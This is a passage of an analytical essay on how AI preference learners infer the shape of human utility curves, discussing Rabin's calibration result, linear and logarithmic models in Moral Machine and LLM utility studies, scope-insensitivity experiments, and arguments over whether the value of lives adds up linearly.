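If the person refuses the bet, the next $110 of gains is worth at most 100 points. If they would also refuse it when $110 richer, the following $110 is worth at most as much as the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the previous $110, so under concave utility it is worth at most 10/11 as much as the whole $110. If the person keeps refusing as they get richer, successive blocks of $110 are worth at most 100, 90.9, 82.6 points and so on, which add up to no more than 1,100 points even with infinitely many blocks.

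By similar reasoning, each $100 lost removes at least 10 percent more utility than the $100 lost two steps earlier. Ten losses of $100 therefore subtract at least 100, 100, 110, 110, 121, 121, 133, 133, 146 and 146 points, or about 1,221 in total. This is more than the 1,100 points that unlimited wealth could add, so no prize is big enough to make up for losing $1,000.

A learner that fitted expected utility to such refusals would infer a ceiling on utility, with no amount of money able to improve this person's life by more than eleven times as much as losing $100 would harm it. An AI managing the person's savings would then turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1 billion, a bet almost anyone would want it to accept.

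The weak point is the premise that people refuse the bet at every level of wealth, since a billionaire might accept it. Limiting the premise to lower levels of wealth doesn't help much. Someone who refuses the bet only when their wealth is below $300,000 must still, at $290,000, refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

Economists more often explain the refusals of small bets by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses from one's current position more heavily than equal gains. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a forum post that draws on Rabin's result, praises expected utility as a theory of how to decide but calls it "completely wrong" as a description of how humans behave. A value learner needs expected utility to be a good description because it infers people's values from their behaviour.

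The same algebra applies to lives. If people disliked causing deaths and so refused, at every scale, an even chance of losing 100 lives or saving 110 more, a learner whose model omits loss aversion would infer that the value of saving lives has a ceiling. It would wrongly conclude that people care little about additional lives when the numbers are large.

### A linear curve for self-driving cars

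Designers can also fix the shape of the curve before the learner sees any data. Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that decides whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They trained it on about 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two groups and asks which the car should sacrifice.

The system describes each option by the number of characters of each of 20 types (such as man, pregnant woman, female doctor or dog), the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. It learns a weight for each feature from a person's choices, then scores an option by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Three extra men therefore change the score exactly three times as much as one extra man, all else equal. The system then averages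 the weights of all 1.3 million people and picks the option with the best average score.

Utility is linear in the number of characters of each type, although the weights can still make a doctor count for more than a dog. The researchers chose this linear form themselves instead of inferring it from the data, in part because it made learning fast enough for millions of voters and gave them a simple way to combine the results. They say a richer form would need new methods.

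However, the computational argument doesn't require counting people linearly. Learning is easy because the score is linear in the weights, so it would have been just as easy if the designers had given the program the logarithm of each count (plus one, to allow for zero) instead of the count itself. The car would then have treated each additional victim as mattering less. Either version of the program would have contained a stance on the value of lives, and few people would accept such a stance because it came from the choice of input features.

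The reported tests can't show whether the linear form is right. In one, the researchers simulated voters with linear preferences. The system agreed with the correct group decision 84.3 percent of the time after 30 choices per voter, and 92.4 percent after 100. In another, they used the real data to compare the averaged model with a vote among the individual models, and the two agreed on 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options. The averaged and individual models were all linear, so a mistake about the shape would have affected both results equally.

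This may do little harm in a self-driving car. The groups on the website have at most five characters, and a car rarely has to choose between killing one person and killing a thousand. The weights would be much less reliable in a system that allocated vaccines.

Other researchers who used the Moral Machine also chose linear scores. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) replaced the 20 characters with more abstract features, such as being female, elderly or non-human, but still weighted them and added them up. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry model with 24 weights to each country's answers, and its utility was also a weighted sum.

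### A logarithmic curve for language models

Mazeika and colleagues made the opposite choice about quantity. To find out whether language models have coherent preferences of their own, they asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked a model each question 20 times, 10 times with the options in each order, and recorded how often it picked each option.

The researchers then gave each outcome a utility with an average and a spread, and adjusted both until the utilities predicted the recorded frequencies. This is a Thurstonian model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in 92 percent of the comparisons held back from fitting, against about 50 percent for random guessing.

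The 92 percent accuracy is strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers have a consistent order. But the score only checks whether the model usually picks the outcome with the higher average, so it doesn't measure the gaps between averages. Any other set of averages in the same order would have scored the same.

In a separate experiment, Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's utility for a lottery with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two were closer in more capable models, which suggests that the gaps have some meaning in those models. But their examples involve money and elections, so the result is weaker support for any particular curve over numbers of lives.

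To compare lives, they estimated utilities for various numbers N of each good X, such as people from a given country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

with separate values of a and b for each good. The logarithm wasn't purely an assumption, since the researchers had estimated a utility for each quantity before fitting it, and they report that it often fitted very well. They also left out any good for which the fit was poor, so the published comparisons cover only cases where the logarithm worked. And a good fit doesn't show that a model values each further life less. The estimated gaps come from choice frequencies, so a model that hesitates according to the ratio of two numbers could produce a logarithm in the same way as the people who picked 2N over N 90 percent of the time.

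The most widely shared results were the exchange rates, such as the estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. If d is 0.5, one life of the favoured group is worth about 2.7 of the other when a is 0.5, and about 12 when a is 0.2, which gives a flatter curve. The model's preference between the groups is equally strong in both cases, but when it is less sensitive to numbers, more people are needed to offset that preference. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come partly from scope insensitivity.

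Critics also questioned how the models interpreted the choices. The prompts asked which of two observations about the world a model would prefer, and a model might have treated these as two pieces of news, without assuming that saving one group meant losing the other. One critic reran the experiment with prompts that spelled out both groups' fates in each option. With these prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. One of the researchers replied that they had meant the models to compare states of the world with an assumed baseline, and that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. The conference version lists the unstated baseline as a limitation.

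Arctotherium later ran further comparisons with a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. Repeating the method can show whether the rankings persist, but not whether the logarithm was the right curve for quantity.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with better ones. They simulated a citizens' assembly, with six artificial citizens voting on each question, and retrained a small Llama model to reproduce the share of votes for each option. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The vote shares are ambiguous in the same way as the earlier 90 percent. If five of the six citizens prefer one option and four prefer another, a Thurstonian fit will put the first further ahead of its alternative than the second. But the citizens may just disagree more about the second while each caring about it as strongly.

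### Two curves that fit the same choices

Suppose a learner has seen people compare rescues of up to 1,000 lives and has fitted the utility curve 3.17 ln N, where N is the number of lives saved. It has no data beyond that point, so the rest of the curve depends on the designer's formula. One designer extends the curve as a straight line with the slope it has at 1,000 lives, so every further thousand lives adds 3.17 points. Another uses 21.90 + 3.17 × (1 − 1,000/N), which levels off just below 25.1. Both extensions match the fitted curve's value and slope at 1,000 lives.

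| Lives saved | Score with a straight extension | Score with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 10,000 | 50.4 | 24.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,189 | 25.1 |

Suppose an AI must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a gamble that saves a million people if it succeeds but only one if it fails. With the straight extension, the AI takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 0.7 percent, while with the ceiling it does so only above 87 percent. If the designer had continued the logarithm instead, the threshold would have been 50 percent.

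## Evidence that insensitivity to numbers is a mistake, and its limits

Nobody in the bird study contradicted themselves, because each shopper was asked about only one number of birds. Someone who offered $80 to save 2,000 birds wasn't asked about 200,000. The randomly assigned groups offered similar amounts on average, which suggests that the same shoppers would have offered about as much for a different number. But people with concave or bounded utility would do that too, so offering similar amounts for different numbers isn't a mistake in itself.

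To call insensitivity to numbers a mistake, a preference learner needs some evidence that people's answers differ from what they value. Researchers have looked for three kinds of evidence: whether valuations change with seemingly irrelevant details, such as a photograph; whether they rise more steeply with quantity when people get help with the numbers; and whether they vary least with quantity among people who are least sure of their answers. Each kind depends on a normative assumption, for example that help with the numbers clarifies people's values instead of pushing them towards someone else's. But these assumptions are weaker than assuming that every bird counts equally.

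### One child against eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, gave 153 students in Jerusalem a chance to donate some of the 20 shekels they had just earned in another experiment. Some students read about one sick child and others about eight. In both cases, a drug would save the one child or all eight if donors raised 1.5 million shekels. Some students also saw names, ages and a photograph, and the single child's picture was cropped from the group photograph.

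| What students saw | Average gift for one child | Average gift for eight | Gave nothing (one / eight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, ages and photograph | 10.71 shekels | 5.03 shekels | 10% / 42% |
| No identifying details | 6.59 shekels | 8.17 shekels | 39% / 23% |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Diminishing value can't explain it, because concave and bounded utility functions still rise with the number of lives. Saving a child along with seven others should be worth at least as much as saving that child alone, but the students gave less than half as much for the group of eight.

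Perhaps the students thought that eight families could raise the money more easily than one. Kogut and Ritov checked this by asking 166 other students how likely the appeal was to succeed, and the answers were nearly the same for all four versions. They also ran a version in which the drug cost a fixed 200,000 shekels per child. Students still said they would give more for one child (38.62 shekels) than for eight (27.85).

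In a second experiment, Kogut and Ritov compared separate evaluation, in which each person judges one option alone, with joint evaluation, in which each person judges several options side by side. This time the group had seven children and did not include the single child. Students who saw only one appeal gave an average of 9.50 shekels to the single child or 5.60 to the group. Students who saw both appeals and could give to either or both gave an average of 2.45 to the single child and 3.04 to the group, not a significant difference. When students could give to only one of the two, 43 out of 62 picked the group, although about a third of the 62 gave nothing.

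Comparison therefore removed the preference for the single child, but giving was still far from proportional to the number of children. When donors were free to divide their gifts, seven children received only 24 percent more than one. Comparison also reduced giving, as students who saw both appeals gave 5.49 shekels in total, much less than others gave to the single child alone. A learner that treated the side-by-side answers as correct would infer that people had given too much to the single child, and would have no evidence that they had given too little to the group. The groups who saw only one appeal had about 30 students each, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

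Sympathy seems to explain much of the pattern. In a third experiment, about paying for gifted children's education, students felt more sympathy for one pictured child from a poor family than for a pictured group. Once Kogut and Ritov adjusted for reported sympathy, the pattern in the offers was no longer significant. But the students rated their sympathy after making their offers, and may have chosen ratings to match them.

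Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, similarly found that people who judge by feeling respond to whether anything is at stake but hardly to how much, while people who calculate respond more steadily to each increase. The Association for Psychological Science's *Enough Is Enough* describes a study in which participants said how much they would donate to save one panda or four. They offered no more for four than for one when the pandas were represented by cute pictures, but significantly more for four when they were represented by dots.

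Four pandas are worth the same whether a researcher shows them as pictures or as dots, so at least one set of answers must be wrong, but the experiment can't show which. The dots make the number easier to see, but the pictures may remind people why they care about pandas. The result may also be unreliable. Toma and Bell (2022) note in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* that laboratory attempts to make people more responsive to scope, including Hsee and Rottenstreich's, have not replicated consistently.

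### Help with the numbers

People's answers may barely change with a number because they don't know whether it is large. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar foreign exam, and some also learned the exam's average or its range.

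| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

These students didn't know what the scores meant, so the top row is not evidence that they see little difference between a weak applicant and a strong one. Hsee and colleagues think the shoppers in the bird study likewise couldn't tell whether 2,000 dead birds was a lot. They predict that offers would have risen more steeply with the number of birds if each person had seen all three numbers. They cite a 1998 study in which people who valued several sizes of a good were much more sensitive to size than people who valued only one.

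Toma and Bell tested this kind of help on experts, 191 US federal employees whose jobs involve evidence about government programs (13 percent of those invited). Each official read descriptions of hypothetical programs that listed how many people a program would reach, what it would achieve and how long the effects would last. The officials then chose the highest cost at which they would fund each program. Toma and Bell multiplied the features to get each program's impact in person-years. Versions of the same program varied in impact by factors of up to 1,000.

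Two aids made the task easier. One showed two versions of a program side by side. The other was a calculator that turned each possible price into an annual cost per person helped, using only information already on the page. Toma and Bell repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public and added a version with both aids. The table gives the exponent in each case, where 1 would mean valuations were proportional to impact.

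| | Officials | General public |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Calculator | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Both aids | not tested | 0.60 |

An exponent of 0.33 means that the officials value a program with ten times the impact about 2.1 times as much. With the side-by-side display, they value it about 3.9 times as much.

Toma and Bell's model helps show what a learner could conclude from this. In the model, an official starts with a default guess about a program and moves only a fraction λ of the way towards what the evidence supports. If the official's true weight on impact is w, researchers observe a slope of λw. That slope is the exponent if both impact and value are measured in logarithms.

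- An exponent of 0.33 could mean that officials value impact proportionally (w = 1) and move a third of the way (λ = 0.33).
- It could also mean that they read the evidence perfectly (λ = 1) and truly have diminishing value (w = 0.33).
- If an aid raises λ without changing w, the slope it produces is a lower limit on w, because λ can't be more than 1. The officials' true exponent would then be at least 0.59.

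This would rule out the view that the flatness is entirely a preference, but it would leave every exponent from 0.59 to 1 open.

The lower limit holds only if the aids clarify what people value without changing it, and there are reasons to doubt that. Once the calculator shows a cost per person, an obvious way to answer is to apply one acceptable price per person every time, which is linear aggregation. The side-by-side display always put the highest-impact version next to a weaker one. Officials clearly distinguished the two, but responded less to whether the weaker one had a tenth or a thousandth of the impact. They may have reacted more to which version was better than to the size of the difference. Toma and Bell themselves warn that making one feature easier to judge can give it too much weight.

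Both aids worked mainly by lowering the prices people would pay for weak programs, while the prices for the strongest programs hardly changed. If the aided answers are the true ones, people had been overvaluing small benefits. An AI that took the price of the smallest program as correct and scaled it up in proportion would make the error worse.

In a further survey, Toma and Bell asked 250 people more directly how much a program's valuation should change when its impact increases by a factor of 10. The most common answer, and the median, was 10. Most of these people apparently endorse linear aggregation for government programs, at least when asked for a general rule. However, the question contained the number 10, which may have suggested the answer.

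The officials also differed a lot in how sensitive they were. The most sensitive quarter gave answers roughly proportional to impact, while the least sensitive quarter valued a program about the same when its impact was 1,000 times greater. Each person gave only six answers, so some officials will have landed in each group by chance. Still, if a preference learner fits one curve to everybody, that curve may describe few individuals well.

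### Unsure people give flatter answers

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) use the title term to mean people's doubt about which decision would be best for them by their own standards. People can have this doubt even when the outcome is certain. For example, someone may know exactly how many birds a net will save and still have little idea how much to pay for it.

In *Behavioral attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2026) ran 30 experiments on decisions ranging from saving and taxes to forecasting and policy evaluation. In each, they varied a quantity that ought to affect the decision and asked participants how likely it was that they had failed to choose the best option. In 93 percent of the experiments, people who were less sure of their choice responded less to the quantity. An earlier version of the paper reports that in the tasks with objectively correct answers,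 responses always changed less with the quantity than they should have.

People responded most strongly near what Enke and colleagues call simple points, where the right decision is obvious, and less strongly further away. This could explain the bird offers. Zero birds is a simple point, since almost everyone would pay nothing to save none. People can tell that saving 2,000 birds is worth more than saving none, but they have little else to guide them, so their offers level off. A learner would then see a concave curve even if the person valued every bird equally.

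Toma and Bell found some support for this among the officials, who were more sensitive to impact when they were more certain of their answers. They found no such relationship among the public, although people who did better on a short maths test were more sensitive.

Evidence about uncertainty helps more with detecting a likely mistake than with correcting it, because an error measured in a forecasting task may not apply when people value birds. People may also feel unsure because they are torn about what a bird is worth, and better arithmetic wouldn't resolve that.

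Gambles pose a related problem, because learners use people's choices between them to measure how much extra units matter. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared gambles with riskless "mirrors". The mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 is 10 percent of $25 for certain, which is $2.50. Attitudes to risk can't affect what someone should pay for a mirror. Yet participants misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as they valued the gambles, and those who made larger errors with the mirrors also showed stronger anomalies with the gambles. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a mistake caused by complexity.

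Other economists dispute this. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment*, found that 75 percent of the participants made errors on the comprehension questions and that the similarity came from this group. These participants also picked plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, replied that the effect among the other 25 percent disappears only in the median and remains in the average. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, objected separately that the method of eliciting values was flawed.

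The confused majority's answers are poor evidence of what they value, whether complexity or bad instructions confused them. The dispute therefore matters to a value learner mainly for the people who understood the task. If Banki and colleagues are right, those people's caution towards gambles may well be a real preference, and an AI that corrected it would be overriding them.

### When language models give the ratings

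Language models show a particularly large difference between separate and joint evaluation. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When nine models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. They then tested two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, in two more conditions.

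| What the model could see | Exponent | £10 win compared with £1 win |
|---|---|---|
| One sum at a time | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 times as good |
| One sum at a time, with its own earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times as good |
| All the sums in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 7–10 times as good |

The list lets the model compare outcomes, but it also changes the answer format, and a model that fills in a whole list may just spread its numbers evenly across the scale. In the middle condition, the model still gives one answer at a time and the curve still straightens, so comparison probably has an effect of its own. The pattern also held when the outcomes were changes in share prices.

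The single ratings would poorly predict the models' choices. An agent whose utility for money had an exponent between 0.16 and 0.20 would value a 50 percent chance of winning £10 at only 13p to 31p. In Marks and Vollberg's choice task, the same two models took at least 94 percent of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure option.

These ratings come from models judging small sums of money, so they aren't evidence of how people value lives. But they matter to developers who use a model's answers in place of human ratings. Suppose a developer has a model score outcomes and trains a preference learner on the scores. The learner may infer that size barely matters if each prompt shows one outcome, but that value is almost linear in size if the prompt lists the outcomes together. The developer may have chosen the format only to save money, and collecting more ratings in the same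 format wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Budgets, doubts and the satisfaction of giving

People's answers could also change little with the number of lives for reasons other than confusion about numbers or placing a low value on extra lives. Limited household budgets and substitutes (other ways of getting a similar good) explain little of the bird study's results. Toma and Bell's results further weaken the budget explanation, because the officials were spending a department's money rather than their own and their answers were still far from proportional.

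People may also offer little more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000 because they doubt that the larger scheme will work. But doubt would have to be extreme to explain the offers by itself. If people valued every bird equally and were certain the small scheme would work, offering $88 instead of $8,000 would mean they gave the large scheme about a 1 percent chance. Toma and Bell told officials to assume that each program would work exactly as described, and found no sign that officials became less certain of their valuations as impact increased. Doubt may still partly explain why offers rise so little in surveys that don't give this instruction.

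Satisfaction from the act of giving, whatever the number of birds, is harder to rule out. Economists often call this satisfaction warm glow, and Kahneman and Knetsch described it in 1992 as "the purchase of moral satisfaction". The officials weren't giving away their own money, but Toma and Bell suggest that they might get a similar satisfaction from launching a new program, whatever its size.

This explanation is compatible with linear aggregation. Suppose people get about $80 worth of satisfaction from giving and also value each bird at 0.004 cents. They would offer about $80 for 2,000 birds, $81 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, which fits the survey well. For 100 million birds they would offer around $4,100. If their offers instead followed a power curve with the exponent of 0.02 estimated from the same survey, they would offer about $99. So flat offers don't show that people value each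 additional bird less. The satisfaction is a real benefit, but it belongs to the giver, and an AI that donated without the person noticing wouldn't produce it, so a learner should try to estimate it separately from the value of the birds.

Economists disagree about which test would show that people's survey answers make sense. In a scope test, researchers check whether people offer to pay statistically significantly more for a larger amount of a good. Defenders of contingent valuation point out that economic theory requires only that people value the larger amount more, not that they value it more by any particular amount. Critics object that this makes the test too easy to pass, because with enough respondents, a 10 percent increase in the amount offered for a hundred times as many birds would count as a success.

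Critics favour a stricter adding-up test. In a hypothetical example, one group says what it would pay to save 2,000 birds. A second group hears that it has already paid for those birds and that they are safe, then says what it would pay to save another 198,000. A third group says what it would pay to save all 200,000. Apart from a small correction for the money already spent, the first two amounts should add up to the third.

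The adding-up test is useful because people who value each additional bird less can still pass it. If the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and all 200,000 are worth $88, the next 198,000 should be worth $8. If people offered $80 for them instead, they would be valuing the two groups at $160 in total when offered separately, but at $88 when offered together. No consistent valuation of the birds alone, whether linear, concave or bounded, could explain that.

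Such a failure still wouldn't prove that people had made a mistake. Someone who enjoys giving might reasonably pay for the experience twice. Kahneman and colleagues would expect the same failure for a different reason, because people who are expressing an attitude towards dying birds will express it again each time they are asked. The test can therefore provide evidence against diminishing value for birds, but a learner can't use it to determine which explanation is right instead.

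### Why joint evaluation is not automatically truer

Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation, in which people compare options, is usually better because it makes trade-offs visible, but they don't think it is always better. A learner therefore shouldn't automatically trust what people say when they can compare.

People often compare options when they choose, but then live with only the one they chose. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) treats this difference as a general source of bad predictions and choices. In a shop, a buyer can hear that an ugly pair of loudspeakers sounds slightly better than an attractive pair. At home there is nothing to compare them with, so the buyer doesn't notice the better sound but sees the ugly speakers every day. Similarly, a $70,000 job can look clearly better than a $60,000 one on paper, but the person who takes it may mostly notice that the work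 is tedious.

This argument is much weaker when the good is someone else's life. Hsee and colleagues say that it applies mainly to choices meant to improve the chooser's own experience. A donor may feel no better after saving eight children than after saving one, but seven more children are alive. An AI therefore has some reason to trust separate evaluation when people spend money on themselves, but more reason to trust comparison when the choice is about rescuing others.

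But even in moral questions, comparison can distract people from something they care about. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment about settling a dispute between neighbours. In joint evaluation, 75 percent of participants found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. In separate evaluation, 71 percent rated the equal split as more acceptable. If joint evaluation always reveals people's values better, these participants cared little about equality. It seems just as likely that seeing the two amounts together made the extra $100 hard to ignore.

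A learner that prefers joint evaluation must also decide which options people should compare. Hsee and colleagues expect a given difference in test scores to matter more when the range is narrow than when it is wide. By the same reasoning, 2,000 birds may seem like a lot next to 20 but very few next to 200,000. The choice of options would then affect how much people value each one, and an AI that learned from one list could misjudge a rescue far larger than any on it.

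## Whether the value of money and lives should add up linearly

Better questions can make people's answers respond more to quantity, but they don't determine how much the answers should rise. To correct offers that barely change with quantity, a preference learner still needs a rule for how much they should change. Linear aggregation is the usual candidate, and the case for it is much stronger for lives than for money.

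### Money and its owner

Money is a means, so it is usually no mistake for a person to value each extra dollar less than the one before, and a preference learner has no reason to correct for this. But the value diminishes this way only when one person gets all the money. If an AI gives $1,000 to each of 500 equally poor people, the last recipient gains as much as the first, so the total benefit is proportional to the number of recipients. And if a charity can save a life with every $5,000 it receives, the value of donations grows with the amount given in the same way that the value of lives saved grows with their number, whether or not that growth is linear. A learner that fitted a single curve to all dollars would treat a donor's millionth dollar as nearly worthless to the charity because it is nearly worthless to the donor.

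### Yudkowsky's argument for adding lives up

Yudkowsky defends linear aggregation in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. The argument has three main premises:

- Saving more lives is better than saving fewer.
- The worth of saving one life doesn't depend on how many people exist on the other side of the planet, or of the universe.
- It is worse to spend $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 people apiece than to spend $100 on one effort that saves 50,000.

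The third premise follows from the first if one counts everybody saved, though it may look like the premise that requires multiplication. For the same money, the five efforts save 25,000 people and the single effort saves 50,000. Someone who values each option by the square root of the total number saved scores them 158 and 224, and so also picks the single effort.

The third premise rules out applying the curve separately to each effort. A donor who took the square root of the number saved by each effort, then added up the results, would score the five small efforts at 354 and the large one at 224. The donor would therefore choose the small efforts, and 25,000 more people would die.

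The second premise rules out a different set of curves. If an AI values the world at the square root of the number of people alive, then saving one person is worth less in a crowded world than in an empty one. Linearity comes from combining the two premises:

| How the AI values lives | Does one rescue's worth depend on people elsewhere? | Does splitting a rescue into five change its total worth? |
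|---|---|---|
| Square root of the number each effort saves | No | Yes |
| Square root of everyone alive | Yes | No |
| Linear | No | No |

If splitting a rescue into smaller ones doesn't change its total value, saving *n* people at once is worth the same as *n* separate rescues of one person each. If each of those rescues is worth the same amount *c* regardless of everyone else's situation, saving *n* people is worth *cn*.

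Yudkowsky also discusses the donors who gave more for one sick child than for eight. If the good fortune of seven other children made it less valuable to help this one, the billions of children already alive should make it less valuable too. It would also be odd for the world to improve when it gains one happy child and then get worse when it gains seven more. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the eight children are worth less than the one, but it doesn't count against a concave curve, because total value on that curve keeps rising with each child.

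A critic could accept that people elsewhere don't matter to a choice and still reject linear utility. Take u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/1,000), which never exceeds 1. Adding 8 billion people to every outcome shrinks all the differences in utility by the same factor, so an AI with this function makes the same choices, even between gambles, as it would in an empty world. Linear utility requires each life to add the same amount, and Yudkowsky does assert this. He claims that two separate harms are exactly twice as bad as one, and that a 50 percent chance of a harm counts exactly half as much as the harm. The second claim concerns risk, and someone could reject it while agreeing that every life matters equally.

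The best support for the view that the value of an additional life doesn't depend on people elsewhere is how strange the alternative is. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) discusses "variable-value" theories, in which each additional life adds less value the more people there are. If the count includes everyone who has ever lived, a couple's reasons to have a child depend partly on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this absurd, because "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

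### Boredom is not linear either

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory, answered Yudkowsky in 2009 by comparing scope insensitivity with boredom. Hardly anyone would pay a hundred times as much to watch a film a hundred times as to watch it once, and nobody considers this a failure to multiply. So an argument for valuing lives linearly should not apply equally well to films.

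The good feeling people get from saving strangers doesn't show that strangers' lives are valuable apart from that feeling. Watching a good film feels good too, and people don't value watching films apart from the feeling. Dai argues that a person could decide to treat saving two people as twice as important as saving one, even if it doesn't feel twice as good.

Yudkowsky's argument passes the test. The hundredth viewing of the film is worth less because the same person has already watched it ninety-nine times. The hundredth person rescued has not experienced the other rescues, and would lose as much by dying as the first. Rewatching the film is more like saving the same person a hundred times.

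But passing the test doesn't settle what a learner should infer. Someone can agree that every life matters fully to the person living it and still care less about each additional stranger. Dai also doubts that scope insensitivity is an arithmetic error, because the brain multiplies by eight without much trouble in other contexts and the insensitivity starts with numbers as low as two. It looks more like an adaptation, as boredom does. That seems right, but an adaptation can still lead people to do things they would reject on reflection.

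Dai guesses, without offering evidence, that people who thought carefully would choose to reduce their boredom without eliminating it, and to become more empathetic without becoming fully linear. The worry is that someone who removed all scope insensitivity might sacrifice everything else they value for strangers who care little about them. Giving strangers a low weight doesn't prevent this, but only raises the number of strangers required. If a stranger's life counts for a millionth as much as one's own child's and strangers add up linearly, then 1,000,001 strangers outweigh the child.

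### Which quantity the curve covers

People who defend concave value for lives have to say which quantity it is concave in. The most principled choice is probably the total number of people alive, since that treats every rescue as a contribution to the same world. But then the value of ordinary rescues is almost exactly linear in the number of people saved.

Suppose an AI values the world at the square root of the number of people in it, and 8 billion people will be alive whatever it does. Saving one more person adds 1/(2√8,000,000,000), or about 0.0000056. Saving a million more adds about 5.59, which is about 999,970 times as much. The ratio is close to a million because the slope of the curve barely changes between 8 billion and 8.001 billion.

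The AI still values lives nonlinearly at larger scales, since it considers a world of 8 billion people only 1.41 times as good as a world of 4 billion. Even the bounded function n/(n + 1,000) is nearly linear if *n* is the world's population, since it makes saving a million people 999,875 times as valuable as saving one. So a learner could observe perfectly proportional choices about rescues and still not know whether the person's utility has an upper bound.

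Concavity over the total can't explain the flat offers for birds either, because it predicts the opposite pattern. The shoppers presumably imagined the same number of birds surviving if the nets went up, and the three groups differed only in how many would die without them. On any concave curve, each further death matters more because fewer birds remain. Ignoring budget limits, the offer for 200,000 birds should then have been at least 100 times the offer for 2,000, but it was only 1.1 times as large.

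The flat offers must therefore come from something narrower than the total. One possibility is the share of a particular group that is saved. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people judged saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In one of their studies (described in Slovic's *Valuing life*, 2024), respondents said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. The second answer would have stayed at 9,000 if respondents had cared only about the number saved, and risen to 174,000 if they had cared only about the share.

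An AI that learned to value the share of a population saved would value the same rescue differently depending on how the population was defined. If 9,000 people live in a town of 15,000 within a region of 290,000, the AI would value rescuing them much more if a report mentioned only the town.

Another possibility is that people care about how much difference they themselves make. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from true benevolence, which it describes as a desire that the world be better. It shows that people who want to make a difference can defeat their own shared aim as a group when they combine that desire in a natural way with caution about risk.

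Suppose a hundred donors can each save 100 people for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving 300. If each donor values a rescue at the square root of the number of people they personally save, the certain rescue scores 10 and the gamble 8.7, so they all choose the certain rescue and save 10,000 people in total. If they had all gambled and their chances were independent, they would have saved 15,000 on average, and more than 10,000 in over 99.9 percent of cases. A hundred copies of an AI that each handled one rescue would make the same mistake if the AI had learned to value lives this way from what individual donors say about their own gifts.

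### What people want for themselves

Surveys about rescues usually measure what bystanders would give and rarely include the people who need rescuing, whose preferences are much stronger and add up differently.

In a hypothetical city of a million residents, each resident values their own survival at 1 unit and also cares weakly about strangers. If a rescue saves *n* residents from a disaster, each resident values the strangers' survival at 0.001 × n/(n + 10) units, which never reaches 0.001. The table adds up these values across all residents, ignoring the tiny overlap between the people rescued and those who value them as strangers.

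| Residents saved | Value to those saved | Value to everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| 100 | 100 | 909 | 1,009 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 999 | 10,999 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |

Saving 100 people instead of 10 only doubles the sum, because altruistic concern makes up most of it. But saving 100,000 instead of 10,000 multiplies the sum by about nine. Although everybody's concern for strangers has a ceiling, the sum still grows linearly at large numbers because each additional survivor adds their own wish to live. A learner that surveyed only bystanders would have only the data in the third column, and would infer that saving 100,000 people is worth almost no more than saving 10,000.

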